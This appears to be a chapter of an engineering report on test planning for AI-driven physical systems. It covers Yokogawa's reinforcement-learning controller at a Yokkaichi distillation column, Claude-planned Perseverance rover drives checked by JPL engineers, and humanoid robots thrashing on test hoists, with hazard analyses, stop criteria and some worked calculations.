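| Entry by hand | Operators, using AI values that they accepted | Operators reviewed each proposal before entering it. | The effect of rejected proposals, and faults in the direct link to the valves |
| Direct control | The AI, within fixed limits | Operators monitored the column and could stop the AI. | Disturbances that did not occur |

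The AI needed about 30 learning trials on the simulator, according to Chemical Processing. Yokogawa wrote in 2022 that the plant model came from design information, while Sakura said the team used actual plant data. Both may be true, but the difference matters because a model built from design drawings alone does not include worn valves or dirty heat exchangers.

In the review, the team compared the AI's proposals with past operating data and looked at what it would have done when problems occurred. The team then used live data to check stability and product quality, and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with the AI's instructions. The operators' judgement draws on knowledge that no simulator contains, but this check is hard to repeat because two veterans may disagree. Control Global reports a clearer rule, that the model went back to training if the team could not explain its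 behaviour or if its energy benefit was uncertain.

Operators then entered the AI's values by hand for six months, so the AI's decisions reached the real column but a person could refuse each one. At one proposal every 15 minutes, six months of continuous use would produce about 17,000 proposals. The refusals would be the most informative part of that record, because each one marks a disagreement between the AI and an experienced operator. The companies have not published how many proposals the operators refused or why. If operators refused proposals often, the column was mostly responding to a mixture of human and AI control, and its good behaviour is weak evidence about the AI alone.

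For direct control, engineers connected the AI to the plant's control system and added rule-based limits on what it could do. According to Sakura, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The existing alarms stayed active, as did the interlocks, which block an action unless set conditions hold. Emergency shutdown and fire protection systems remained in place as backup. The companies also planned how staff would respond to an AI malfunction.

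As on the X-62A, stopping the AI is not enough, because feed and heat keep arriving and operators must still know how to set the valves themselves. *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook from Japan's economy ministry (METI), which subsidised the project, describes a similar concern at another company, Kansai Electric Power, which found that its power stations still relied on veterans to deal with accidents and feared that automating normal work would erode staff skills. Yokkaichi has had more than four years of AI control, so a test plan should include regular periods of manual operation to keep operators able to take over.

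### Lost production as a test hazard

Nobody had to stand near a moving machine in this test. The most likely harm was off-specification product, which the plant would have to purify again or discard. The worst possible harm was a release of flammable butadiene. Interlocks and shutdown systems guard against a release, but they may not react to a column that is running safely but making off-specification product, so that hazard needs separate protection.

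Lost production therefore needs its own row in the test hazard analysis and its own stop criterion. A plan could require operators to take over if the level stays more than 10% from its target for five minutes. This criterion is useful because laboratory results for purity can arrive after the plant has made a lot of bad product. The plan should also specify where that product will go, how much of it the plant can accept, and who may decide to continue.

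The project's acceptance criterion for duration was that the column run entirely under the AI's control for at least 30 days before a planned shutdown, according to the Chemical Processing article by Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president. The column ran for 35 days. A drawback of requiring uninterrupted running time is that every precautionary stop counts against success.

The operators appear to have felt some of this tension. A member of the plant staff recalled several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Staff also told Yokogawa that they could simply stop the AI if things went wrong, yet these operators asked first. A safety observer should not have to ask, so it would be better to let operators stop the AI freely, record each stop with its reason, and count only the stops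 that the AI's behaviour made necessary.

### What the companies report

Yokogawa reported in 2022 that all the column's product met its standards, that the companies shipped it, and that human intervention was "basically" unnecessary. Sakura said more definitely in 2026 that there had been no manual takeover and no off-specification product. An operator adjusting the valves every 15 minutes would have made 3,360 adjustments over the same period.

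Hasegawa wrote that under manual operation the column had made good product most of the time, apart from occasional brief upsets, and that output during the test equalled an average period of normal operation. The operators might also have got through those 35 days without an upset, so the quality result doesn't show that the AI outperformed them. The stronger evidence for the AI is that it could do the operators' job at all, since conventional automation had failed at it.

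Plant staff gave a band of plus or minus 5% around the target liquid level and said they hoped to reach about 2%. They did not say how much of the time the level stayed within the band, or how well operators had held the level by hand. The published figures therefore do not show whether the AI controlled the level better than people did.

After the maintenance shutdown, the field test continued until the companies announced formal adoption on 30 March 2023. Yokogawa reports that over this period of nearly a year, the AI used 40% less steam than manual control and coped with outside temperatures that varied by about 40°C. According to a footnote, the comparison covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not all the steam used by the column or the plant. Without the tonnage of steam, readers cannot convert the percentage into a saving for the site.

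METI expected the automation to save about 70 person-days of work a year. With eight-hour days and an adjustment every 15 minutes, that comes to a little under one minute per adjustment, which is plausible.

### How far the evidence reaches

Almost everything known about the test comes from Yokogawa and its customer. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's report of Sakura's talk. Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant* (2022) restates the companies' announcement, and METI's casebook draws on interviews with the companies it describes. The 2018 and 2020 technical papers that Yokogawa cites concern a simulated vinyl acetate plant, so they support the algorithm but not the results at Yokkaichi.

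Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA, 2021) includes a Yokogawa and JSR system among seven worked examples of how to assess the reliability of AI in plants. *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* describes the examples as based on actual assessments. The summary of the examples dates from March 2021, ten months before direct control began, so it cannot confirm how the AI performed. The project's leaders at Yokogawa and JSR had both sat on the committee that drew up METI's guidelines in this field.

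ENEOS Materials has used the AI routinely for more than four years, and Sakura reports no problems related to the model. Although this account comes from the customer, the continued use is probably the best evidence that the AI handles ordinary operation well, since a company would have good reason to switch off a controller that was causing it to lose butadiene.

A 35-day run is likely to miss rare disturbances. An event that occurs once a year on average has about a 91% chance of not occurring in any given 35 days. A later section covers the statistics of runs without failures. The 35-day run also took place in a single winter. The AI met summer heat and further changes in the feed over the following year, but the companies have not published a list of the disturbances it met. A long quiet run shows that the AI can control the column in the conditions that arose, but not what it would do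 if the waste heat failed suddenly, a valve stuck or a level sensor drifted.

The METI casebook describes the same difficulty in building AI for fault detection. A short trial cannot collect enough data on a fault that occurs only about once a year. Its remedy is to use simulators and physical models that cover both normal and abnormal operation. To test a controller, engineers can cut the waste heat or freeze a valve in the simulator and watch the response. They can then practise the handover to manual control on the real column while it is running steadily, without creating the fault.

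As with the X-62A's safety trips, outsiders also do not know how often the rule-based limits cut in.

### Testing again after the maintenance shutdown

The 35-day run ended when the plant closed for scheduled maintenance. Maintenance can change a column in ways that affect a learned controller. A heat exchanger transfers more heat after cleaning, and a repaired valve may let through a different flow at the same setting.

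Yokogawa's accounts of what happened next are difficult to reconcile. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa says that the plant was modified during the shutdown and that "the same AI control model could remain in use". Matsubara cited this as a sign of robustness. But in its case study, Yokogawa says that engineers modified the model using data from ENEOS Materials, and that a new, more stable version began operating in April 2022. Perhaps the old model still worked and the team chose to improve it anyway. If the new version replaced the old one at restart, the year of operation is evidence of how well the new version worked, and the claim that a model kept working after changes to the plant loses most of its support.

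None of these accounts describes the tests the team ran before it returned control to the AI. After a shutdown that changed both the plant and the model, a cautious plan would start with technicians moving each valve through its range and recalibrating the sensors. They would then compare the column's first responses with the simulator's predictions. Next, operators would enter the AI's values by hand through at least a few changes in weather and feed. The AI would then resume direct control within narrower limits, which the team would widen as results came in.

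Staff told Yokogawa that if a planned new model does not work, they can go straight back to the current model. That is a sound fallback when only the software has changed. After maintenance, the team would need to test the old model as well, because its record comes from before the column was altered.

### Use at other plants

Yokogawa has sold FKDPP as a service for other plants since February 2023. Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) reports energy savings in heat and steam management and shorter fermentation times in food production. These uses suggest that the method can work beyond one column, but they don't show whether each plant went through six months of entry by hand.

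The training method has also changed. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes a deep-learning system that generates the simulator from two years of a customer's operating data, after which FKDPP learns on it. This should take less effort than building a plant model by hand. However, a simulator learned from records is least reliable in conditions missing from those records. If the waste heat never failed in those two years, the data contain no example of how the column responds, and the AI may first encounter such a failure on the real plant.

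## Mars rover drives planned by a language model

Perseverance, a car-sized rover that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California runs for NASA, has been exploring Mars since February 2021. On 8 and 10 December 2025, it drove along routes planned largely by Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic that can analyse images as well as text. The drives covered 210 and 246 metres, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

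A safety pilot could take over the X-62A within seconds, but nobody on Earth can do the same for a rover. Buntz (2026), in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*, puts the signal time at roughly 4 to 24 minutes each way, depending on the positions of the planets. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives about 20 minutes. With a 20-minute delay each way, a stop command would reach the rover at least 40 minutes after a dangerous movement began. The drive on 10 December lasted two and a half hours, so at its average speed the rover would have travelled about 66 metres in those 40 minutes. In practice, operators do not watch the drive as it happens, but send a plan and see the results later.

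Nobody can repair the rover on Mars. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (Chiu, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes recovery from a mobility failure on another planet as impossible. Perseverance also carries rock samples that a future mission may collect, which has made managers more cautious about changing its software, according to *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a JPL paper on the rover's operations. The team therefore has to find dangerous commands before it sends them, and the rover has to apply its stop criteria by itself.

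### What Claude, the engineers and the rover decided

Human drivers normally study the terrain and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover takes up new instructions. For the December drives, Claude used orbital images and a digital elevation model, which records the height of the ground and so its slope. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and planned a path between them. According to Anthropic, JPL's engineers also gave it data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format JPL developed for earlier rovers.

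Claude did not control the rover during the drives. Perseverance has its own navigation software, AutoNav, which photographs the ground, builds a height map and steers around obstacles between waypoints. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows that on 10 December AutoNav could choose paths only inside "keep-in zones", and that human drivers set the first stretch of the route using pictures the rover had taken of the ground ahead.

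| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| What information Claude received | JPL engineers |
| The first stretch on 10 December | Human drivers |
| The waypoints | Claude, with minor changes by human drivers |
| The exact path between waypoints | AutoNav, inside the keep-in zones |
| Whether to send the plan | JPL engineers |

The keep-in zones are part of the rover's operating envelope, but neither NASA nor Anthropic specifies who drew them. If Claude drew them, a misreading of the terrain could have put both the route and its boundary in the wrong place. A test plan should have a person or separate software draw the zones.

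Some accounts overstate Claude's part. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* (2026) describes the route as "planned and executed entirely" by the model, although AutoNav did the driving. JPL writes that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", which is hard to reconcile with the fact that human drivers set one stretch and made changes.

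The division of work also affects how much credit Claude deserves for the result. In an image description, NASA counts seven waypoints on 10 December, about one every 35 metres, and AutoNav chose the path between them. By the next day, according to Maimone and colleagues, the rover had driven almost 32 km in its automatic obstacle-avoidance mode, nearly all of it without Claude. AutoNav might also have brought the rover safely through mediocre waypoints. However, the actual track closely matched the planned one, which is evidence in Claude's favour because a route through many obstacles would have forced AutoNav to make detours.

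### The check before transmission

A fixed plan is easier to check than a controller that reacts to each new sensor reading, because all its commands exist before the machine moves. Engineers can read, simulate and reject them. They don't need to trust the planner if they can reliably recognise a bad plan. The operators at Yokkaichi could also reject the AI's valve settings, because they entered them by hand, but they could correct a setting after seeing its effect. JPL's engineers had to decide on the whole drive before it began.

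Engineers ran Claude's Rover Markup Language commands through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover. They verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables, which are quantities the rover reports, such as a motor temperature or a wheel angle. The team has to check the commands as well as the route on the map because converting a route into commands can introduce errors, such as swapped coordinates. Human drivers also reviewed the route and changed it before JPL transmitted the plan. If they made those changes after the simulation, the team needed to repeat the simulation, but neither account specifies whether it did.

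JPL says the simulation was meant to make sure that the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. A replica can test this well, because engineers have an exact copy of the software and can see whether it accepts the commands and carries them out in the right order. Anthropic adds that the simulation predicted hazards along the route and checked the rover's projected positions. This is harder to do well, because the results depend on how accurately the simulation represents the ground.

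If the simulated ground comes from the same orbital data as the route, a rock missing from the data will be missing from both, and the simulation won't show that the route runs into it. Small rocks can easily be missing. For example, an orbital map that JPL sent to the rover in December 2025 for another purpose had pixels 50 cm wide.

The figure of 500,000 variables doesn't show how thorough the check was, because coverage depends on which hazards and conditions the engineers try. A simulation of one drive over firm sand would reveal nothing about soft sand, even if it recorded a million variables. A hundred simulated drives with different amounts of wheel slip would be a much better test of whether the rover could get stuck, even if each recorded only ten variables. Neither account lists the hazards and conditions tried or gives the number of runs.

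JPL has used a broader method elsewhere. When its engineers wanted to let AutoNav climb slopes steeper than its original limit of 16 degrees, they ran Monte Carlo studies, which repeat a simulation many times with randomly varied conditions. A comparable acceptance criterion for a route could be:

In 1,000 simulated drives, with wheel slip of up to 60% and starting positions up to 2 metres from the estimate, the rover never leaves the keep-in zones. It stops by itself whenever slip exceeds the set limit.

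The criterion should include starting position because waypoints from an orbital map are useful only if the rover knows where it is on that map. In a narrow corridor, a position error of 2 metres could put the wheels in the sand beside it. Reviewers also have to check the whole keep-in zone, not just the planned line, because AutoNav may take any path inside the zone. Every part of it needs to be safe to drive on or contain only hazards that AutoNav can detect.

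### A correction from images that Claude had not seen

The most informative event in the demonstration came when the rover's drivers corrected Claude's route through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Anthropic reports that ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had.

A reviewer who had only the orbital images might well have approved the original route. Claude's review of its own work had the same weakness. It could catch a waypoint on top of a visible boulder, but not a hazard that the images didn't show. A second language model with the same images would probably not have helped much either. The drivers had the advantage of another source of information, and a test plan should require at least one reviewer to have one.

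JPL writes that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners. This fits Anthropic's account only if JPL meant the orbital data, since human planners also use the rover's pictures. Giving Claude those pictures would probably improve its routes, but the reviewers would then need other independent information to keep their advantage.

Distance and raised ground limit how far ahead ground-level pictures can show the terrain. The drivers could use them to set the first stretch of the route on 10 December, but later stretches depended more on the orbital data and on what AutoNav detected along the way.

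Anthropic calls the drivers' changes minor but does not say how many there were or what would have happened without them. A test team can find out what would have happened by saving the original plan and simulating it with the better terrain information. It can then record separately which changes were preferences and which prevented a hazard. Without this test, a successful drive shows only that Claude and its reviewers together produced a good plan. The team can also test the reviewers by putting known errors in some practice plans and counting how many they find.

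This matters more as the AI takes over more of the planning. JPL's engineers estimate that Claude could halve the time needed to plan a route, and Anthropic lists less training time as one of the benefits. Both would help a team that is short of staff. Maimone and colleagues report that the rover's robotic operations team lost 25 people, about half its size, between September 2024 and December 2025, and could replace only 40% of them because of budget cuts. But with less practice, the drivers could lose some of their skill, as the operators at Yokkaichi could, and their reviews could get worse while the AI's record still looks good.

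### What a terrain model can miss

In 2009, the NASA rover Spirit drove into soft sand. Months of attempts to free it failed, according to Astronomy, and it never moved again. People, not AI, planned Spirit's routes, but the accident shows that a plan can fail because of something missing from the terrain data. An elevation model describes the shape of the ground but not how well it supports a wheel, which can differ greatly between two slopes of the same shape.

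Chiu and colleagues make the same point about Perseverance, whose navigation relies mainly on geometry. Ground that looks passable by its shape can still make the wheels slip. The rover calculates slip by comparing how far its wheels should have moved it with its actual movement, which it measures from successive camera images:

slip = (distance between the two position estimates) / (distance according to the wheels)

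If the wheels turn far enough to cover 10 metres but the images show that the rover moved only 4 metres in the same direction, the slip is 0.6, or 60%.

In late 2024, Perseverance's planners expected an easy climb up a slope called Summerland Trail, because it was moderate and looked like ground the rover had crossed before. The soil was far looser, and many drives ended early because the rover kept slipping, even after the team raised the slip limits. The drivers eventually got the rover up by moving it towards a rockier side of the hill, sometimes driving backwards or across the slope. Experienced people had misjudged the slope, so a human reviewer might not catch the same mistake in an AI's plan.

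The slip limits partly replaced the safety observer used in other tests. The rover can measure slip and stop itself without waiting for instructions from Earth. Stopping is also safer for a rover than for an aircraft, because a parked rover can usually wait while people work out what to do. It is less safe in soft sand, where the rover may already have sunk too far to drive out, so the limit has to end the drive while the wheels still have some grip.

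The onboard check can also fail, because it measures movement from images and needs visible features to do so. Maimone and colleagues report that it has worked 99.83% of the time, but 34 failures, or 42% of the mission's total, occurred on one 75-metre stretch with few such features. For a drive there in December 2024, planners switched off the standard protection against these failures and instead required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose that distance because the rover's design should let it free itself after 20 metres of wheel movement without progress, and the ground had been firm.

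This is a reasonable way to loosen a stop criterion, because the planners decided on it before the drive, set a new limit and had a physical reason for it. The same change would have been much harder to justify on loose soil, where the wheels could dig in between measurements. The accounts of the AI-planned drives don't give the slip limits that applied.

Learned models may eventually add some of the missing information. Chiu and colleagues trained one on about 45 km of Perseverance's driving to predict slip from images. It treats ground as risky if the predicted slip is high or the prediction is very uncertain. When given one passable and one unsuitable patch of ground from data held back from training, the model rated the unsuitable patch as riskier about 87% of the time. The team has also run it on a rover on Earth with the same wheels and suspension as Perseverance. The model's main weakness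 is that it has few examples of the hazard that trapped Spirit. Perseverance has seldom slipped badly, partly because its planners avoid dangerous ground.

### Two drives and the months since

Two successful drives are too few to give a good estimate of the failure rate. A planner whose routes failed one time in five would still have a 64% chance of succeeding twice in a row. Both drives also took place in the same region, two days apart, and people had reviewed the plans. The drives show that the procedure can work, but they are weak evidence of how Claude would perform on other terrain or without corrections.

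The published evidence comes from NASA and Anthropic describing their own work. NASA was demonstrating its technology, and Anthropic sells access to Claude. Buntz attributes his account to both organisations. The paper by Maimone and colleagues covers operations up to 21 December 2025 but doesn't discuss the drives. Neither NASA nor Anthropic names the version of Claude, so a team using a newer version can't tell whether the results apply to it.

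Reports from later in 2026 do not mention a third drive planned by a language model, although JPL may have made one without announcing it. In August, Loupia (2026) wrote in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* that NASA was still testing AI as a tool for preparing routes. Gough (2026) reported in *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* that the rover had driven 45.22 km, a record for driving on another world, and credited AutoNav with about 90% of the distance.

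Perseverance also uses a separate AI system, the On Board Planner, which changes the rover's schedule on the spot to save time and energy (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). Engineers reviewed Claude's routes in advance, but they can't review each of the planner's decisions before it takes effect, so they have to test the planner itself over a wide range of situations and limit what it may change.

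## Humanoid robots tested on a hoist

A two-legged robot falls over if it stops correcting its balance, so laboratories hang humanoid robots from a frame or crane during early tests. heise's *Malfunction* calls this a common way to evaluate movements without damaging the robot in a fall. The hoist can also protect people. The average humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, and almost all have hard shells, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE.

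Two videos that circulated in 2025 appear to show a humanoid robot thrashing while attached to a hoist. In the second, the hoist also came down.

### How a rope can upset a balance controller

Developers often train walking controllers by reinforcement learning on a simulated floor. The trained controller, called a policy, works from a few measurements. The policy in *HAFO* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) receives the robot's joint positions and speeds, its rotation, the direction of gravity, its previous actions and its commands. It does not directly measure the rope's pull or the contact between the feet and the floor, so it can respond to either only through the effect on the robot's movement.

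Gravity acts in opposite ways on a standing and a hanging robot. For a small lean *θ* from the vertical, with the centre of mass at a distance *r* from the pivot, a simple model gives:

standing: angular acceleration = +(*g* / *r*) × *θ*

hanging: angular acceleration = −(*g* / *r*) × *θ*

A standing robot that starts to lean pivots at its feet, and gravity increases the lean. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, the lean nearly triples every 0.3 seconds, so the policy has to learn fast, strong corrections. When the robot hangs from a hoist, it pivots at the hook instead, and gravity pulls it back towards vertical. If its centre of mass is 1 metre below the hook, it swings back and forth about once every 2 seconds. A policy that responds to this swing as it would to a fall pushes with the feet, but there is no floor beneath them, so the legs fly out. The body then swings further, and the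 next correction can be larger.

Dong and colleagues saw this kind of behaviour on a G1, the smaller of the two humanoids in this section from the Chinese company Unitree. A conventional policy responded to the normal swing of the rope with "violent oscillations". In simulation, they scored how jerkily a hanging robot moved under several policies, with lower scores meaning smoother movement. A walking policy that kept the upper body fixed scored 5.66. Their own policy scored 0.38 when trained with simulated rope forces and 4.52 without that training. These results suggest that the force training matters more than the design of the policy, although the team was testing its own method.

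As a precaution, the team usually puts the robot's feet on the floor, adjusts its posture, starts the policy and only then releases the rope. The *Unitree H1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, Unitree's German distributor, gives the same order for the larger H1. The operator lowers the robot until its feet touch the ground and its body is stable, then switches on the walking mode.

Developers who run their own software can more easily get the order wrong. According to the manual, they should enter development mode while the robot is hanging with its motors in damping mode, where the motors resist movement but don't produce it. The robot's feet may be in the air when the developer loads a new policy, so someone has to remember to lower the robot before starting the policy.

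### The factory video of May 2025

The first video spread in early May 2025. It shows a robot attached to a crane or frame suddenly starting to flail, and two men beside it backing away. Ngo (2025), in *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?*, identifies the robot as an H1 and reports that it knocked over equipment. TechSpot describes the video as undated and says only that the robot is "resembling" an H1. heise reports that nobody was injured.

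Accounts differ on how the incident ended. According to heise, an engineer repositioned the support, which had slipped, and switched the robot off. Boing Boing (2025) reports that a worker pulled the crane back and the robot stopped moving once it hung in the air. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction*, an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, says that only a complete power shutdown stopped the robot. The published accounts don't establish which of these actions stopped it, which is what a test planner would most want to know.

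The cause of the malfunction is unconfirmed. heise thought it was probably a coding error. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* reported a theory from a YouTube channel that a tether at the robot's head had made the controller react as if the robot were falling. New Atlas presented this as a possibility and had not heard back from Unitree. Fox News' *'CyberGuy': Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic* presented the same theory as the "root cause" and attributed it to unnamed engineers and experts.

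If Boing Boing's account is right, the tether theory is harder to support, because lifting the robot put its full weight on the tether, which should have made the disturbance worse. The theory could still hold if someone switched the robot off as it was lifted.

### The fallen hoist of July 2025

Cix Liv posted the second video on 19 July 2025. Liv is from REK, a company that stages robot fights and is developing ways for people to pilot the robots with virtual-reality headsets. According to Futurism, the robot hangs from a crane, flails its arms and legs, and brings the crane to the ground. In the video, Liv asks what the team had run. He later wrote that the robot could still walk.

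Nobody had independently verified the clip when Ngo (2025) reported on it in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, and Futurism could not rule out a publicity stunt. Liv had a reason to seek attention, since he asked viewers to make the clip go viral so he could pay for repairs. Ngo identifies the robot as an H1, while Futurism thought it looked like a G1.

Some coverage also mixes up the two incidents. A later Fox News article gives Liv's explanation and quotes the voices from his clip, but it places the robot in a factory in China and says the crane nearly collapsed. Ngo treats the May and July events as separate.

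Liv blamed human error, writing that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". A full-body policy controls the arms and legs together. The other reports cite his post for this explanation, so their agreement adds no evidence. The explanation is plausible because running the policy with the feet off the ground departs from the manual's starting order, and Dong and colleagues saw a hanging robot react violently to a policy that had not been trained for a rope. But Liv's posts, as reported, include no command log and don't identify the policy. According to the manual, the H1 can jitter if its built-in software and a developer's program send commands at the same time. A log would help distinguish between these causes.

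Liv's explanation does not seem to fit the May video. TechSpot describes the robot in that video as walking forward, which suggests that its feet were reaching the floor.

### A hazard analysis for the second incident

A team can plan against the July incident without knowing its exact cause, provided that the analysis covers each plausible one. The following entries are for an H1 on a movable hoist:

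| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The robot thrashes while hanging. It strikes someone or pulls the hoist down on them. |
| Possible causes | (a) The operator starts the policy with the feet off the floor. (b) The policy reacts to the rope's swing as if the robot were falling. (c) Two programs send conflicting commands. (d) The policy is for another version of the robot, with different joints. |
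| Distance of people | Nobody enters the area that the robot can reach on its rope or that the hoist can reach if it falls. |
| Strength of the support | The hoist can withstand a sudden drop and a sideways pull. The team bolts it down or adds weight to its base. |
| Torque limits | Software outside the policy caps every joint while the robot hangs. |
| Start conditions | Both feet carry weight, the rope carries almost none, only one program can send commands, and a second person has checked the software version. |
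| Means of stopping | The safety observer holds a remote control with a damping command. A separate switch cuts the power while the robot hangs. |

A hoist can break or tip over, and each risk needs its own calculation. New Atlas gives the H1's mass as 47 kg, so its weight is about 460 newtons. If the rope has 30 cm of slack and stops the falling robot over 5 cm, the average force on the hook is seven times the robot's weight, or about 3,200 newtons. With 5 cm of slack and the same stopping distance, it is about 920 newtons. A tight rope would reduce the drop further but disturb the policy more, so the team should measure how much slack the policy needs and use only that much.

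A hoist that can easily carry the robot may still tip over. Suppose it has a mass of 60 kg, a hook 2 metres above the middle of its base, and a base that extends 0.5 metres to each side. It starts to tip when the sideways pull reaches about 260 newtons:

(589 N + 461 N) × 0.5 m / 2 m ≈ 260 N

The two forces in brackets are the weights of the hoist and the robot. A robot held still at a 30-degree angle would pull about this hard, and a thrashing one can pull harder. The acceptance test for the hoist should therefore include a sideways pull as well as a hanging weight.

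The limit on torque matters because a leg in the air has nothing to push against. New Atlas gives the H1's joint torque as both 360 newton metres and 365 pound-feet, but 365 pound-feet is about 495 newton metres. Even the lower value is dangerous. Assuming a leg has a moment of inertia of 2 kg m², 360 newton metres would accelerate it at 180 radians per second squared. After 0.05 seconds, a foot 0.8 metres from the hip would be moving at about 7 metres per second. Capping the torque at a tenth of that value would reduce the speed to 0.7 metres per second. The same cap could leave a standing robot's legs too weak to stop it falling, so the team has to raise the limit before slackening the rope.

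The hoist needs its own row in the analysis because it can make the robot thrash, and because it is heavy and can fall over. It can also bring people closer to the robot. The manual's other method is to start the robot from a chair, but someone then has to hold it from behind as it stands up. The hoist is probably the better choice for an untested policy if people can operate it from outside the danger area. If a hoist 2.2 metres high falls over, it can hit someone about 2.2 metres from its base, and the attached robot can land further out.

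A force sensor in the rope would make the start condition less dependent on people's memory. It would read about 460 newtons when the robot hangs and almost nothing when it stands under a slack rope. A simple circuit could block the start signal whenever the reading is above 50 newtons, while sensors under the feet confirm that the feet carry the robot's weight. During the walking trials, the rope sensor would also show when the rope has held the robot up. The plan should count such a trial as a fall, because otherwise the hoist would improve the robot's score.

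More elaborate supports can remove part of the problem. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) describes an active, force-sensing system that protects and guides a small humanoid as it learns, and resets it after failures. The system can't yet carry larger robots. Dong and colleagues instead trained their policy to cope with the rope, and the policy could start with the robot hanging.

### Where a balancing robot can safely stop

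Cutting the power safely stops a robot that hangs from a sound hoist, but makes it fall once it is standing on its own feet. An H1 with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the ground would release about 415 joules in a fall to floor level, and someone may be underneath. The safe way to stop the robot therefore changes when the rope goes slack, so the test plan should specify the correct stop for each stage.

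The robot can also lose power without anyone switching it off. MYBOTSHOP warns that the H1 falls if either of its two batteries runs out. Testers should therefore require a minimum battery level before starting a test, and reattach the rope when the charge drops to a set level above that minimum.

| Way of stopping | What it depends on | Hazard that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Power removal | A support that already carries the robot | A standing robot falls in an uncontrolled direction and may strike or trap someone. |
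| Controlled crouch | Working motors, sensors, software and batteries, and enough time | The limbs keep moving and can strike or pinch someone. The robot may still fall before it is low enough. |
| Tethered stop | A strong, stable hoist and a short rope | The robot swings and may thrash if its policy keeps running. The hoist may tip. |

If the H1 crouches before it loses balance, lowering its centre of mass to 0.45 metres, it falls with about half the energy it would have from standing. Its emergency command switches the motors to damping, which, according to MYBOTSHOP, lowers the robot slowly to the ground. This is gentler than a power cut, but damping doesn't steer the robot, so a robot already moving forward may still topple.

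Whether a moving robot can stop upright depends on its speed and posture when it tries to stop. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained one policy to bring a G1 to a standstill and two estimators to predict whether the attempt would succeed. One estimator learned from the results of earlier stops, and the other gives a danger score based on height, tilt and speed. The system attempts a stop only if both estimates have been favourable for a short period. Otherwise it switches the motors to damping and lets the robot fall.

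In simulation, the stopping policy succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second, and the limit of recovery was roughly 2 to 3 metres per second. In a second simulated test, the team triggered stops near the most dangerous moment of recorded movements such as dances and runs. Stops failed in 9 of 510 trials with low danger scores and in all 30 trials with the highest scores.

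The decision rule approved 3.89% of the stops that were going to fail, and 99.78% of the stops it approved succeeded. If these figures come from the same trials as the 96.4%, the rule must also have rejected roughly a third of the stops that would have worked. That is reasonable when the robot is on a short rope and a fall does little damage, but an unnecessary fall beside a worker is itself a hazard.

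Other researchers train robots to fall in ways that reduce damage to the robot. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a researcher pushed over a G1 that was walking on the spot, and the robot braced itself in a triangular posture. A team that wants to protect people needs a separate acceptance criterion, such as the area within which every part of the robot must land.

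### The planned standard and what makers do meanwhile

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a safety standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. According to ISO's proposal, its standards for driverless trucks exclude robots that need active balance control, and its standards for fixed industrial robots don't cover the risks of moving around. ISO describes the new standard as covering industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels.

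The scope includes only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A remotely piloted fighting robot in an arena would fall outside it for both reasons. A planned second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into particular applications.

Carole Franklin of the US trade association A3 told ZDNet Korea in February 2026 that ISO had approved the project in May 2025 and aimed to publish around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part. Novanta, a company involved in the work, says drafting began in July 2025 and also describes a three-year schedule. In June 2026, ISO listed the document as a committee draft under consultation. It still needed a wider vote and final approval. DIN, the German standards body, has opened a project to adopt it.

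The committee has a hard technical problem. Prather and Keller explain that engineers usually rate a safety function by its dangerous failures per hour, which suits components that break at random. But a balance controller can fail while every component is working, because the floor is slippery or the robot is turning too fast. They found no standard test for how well such a controller prevents falls. They also cite a common rule that a stop must not introduce new hazards, which is difficult for a robot that may have to step or swing its arms to stop.

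Companies are moving ahead before the standard is finished. An October article by Koetsier (2026) is headlined *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*. In August, China proposed creating at least 100 humanoid standards of its own by 2028, including some for testing and safety, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). A Chinese government initiative already aims for regular use of the robots in selected settings by the end of 2026.

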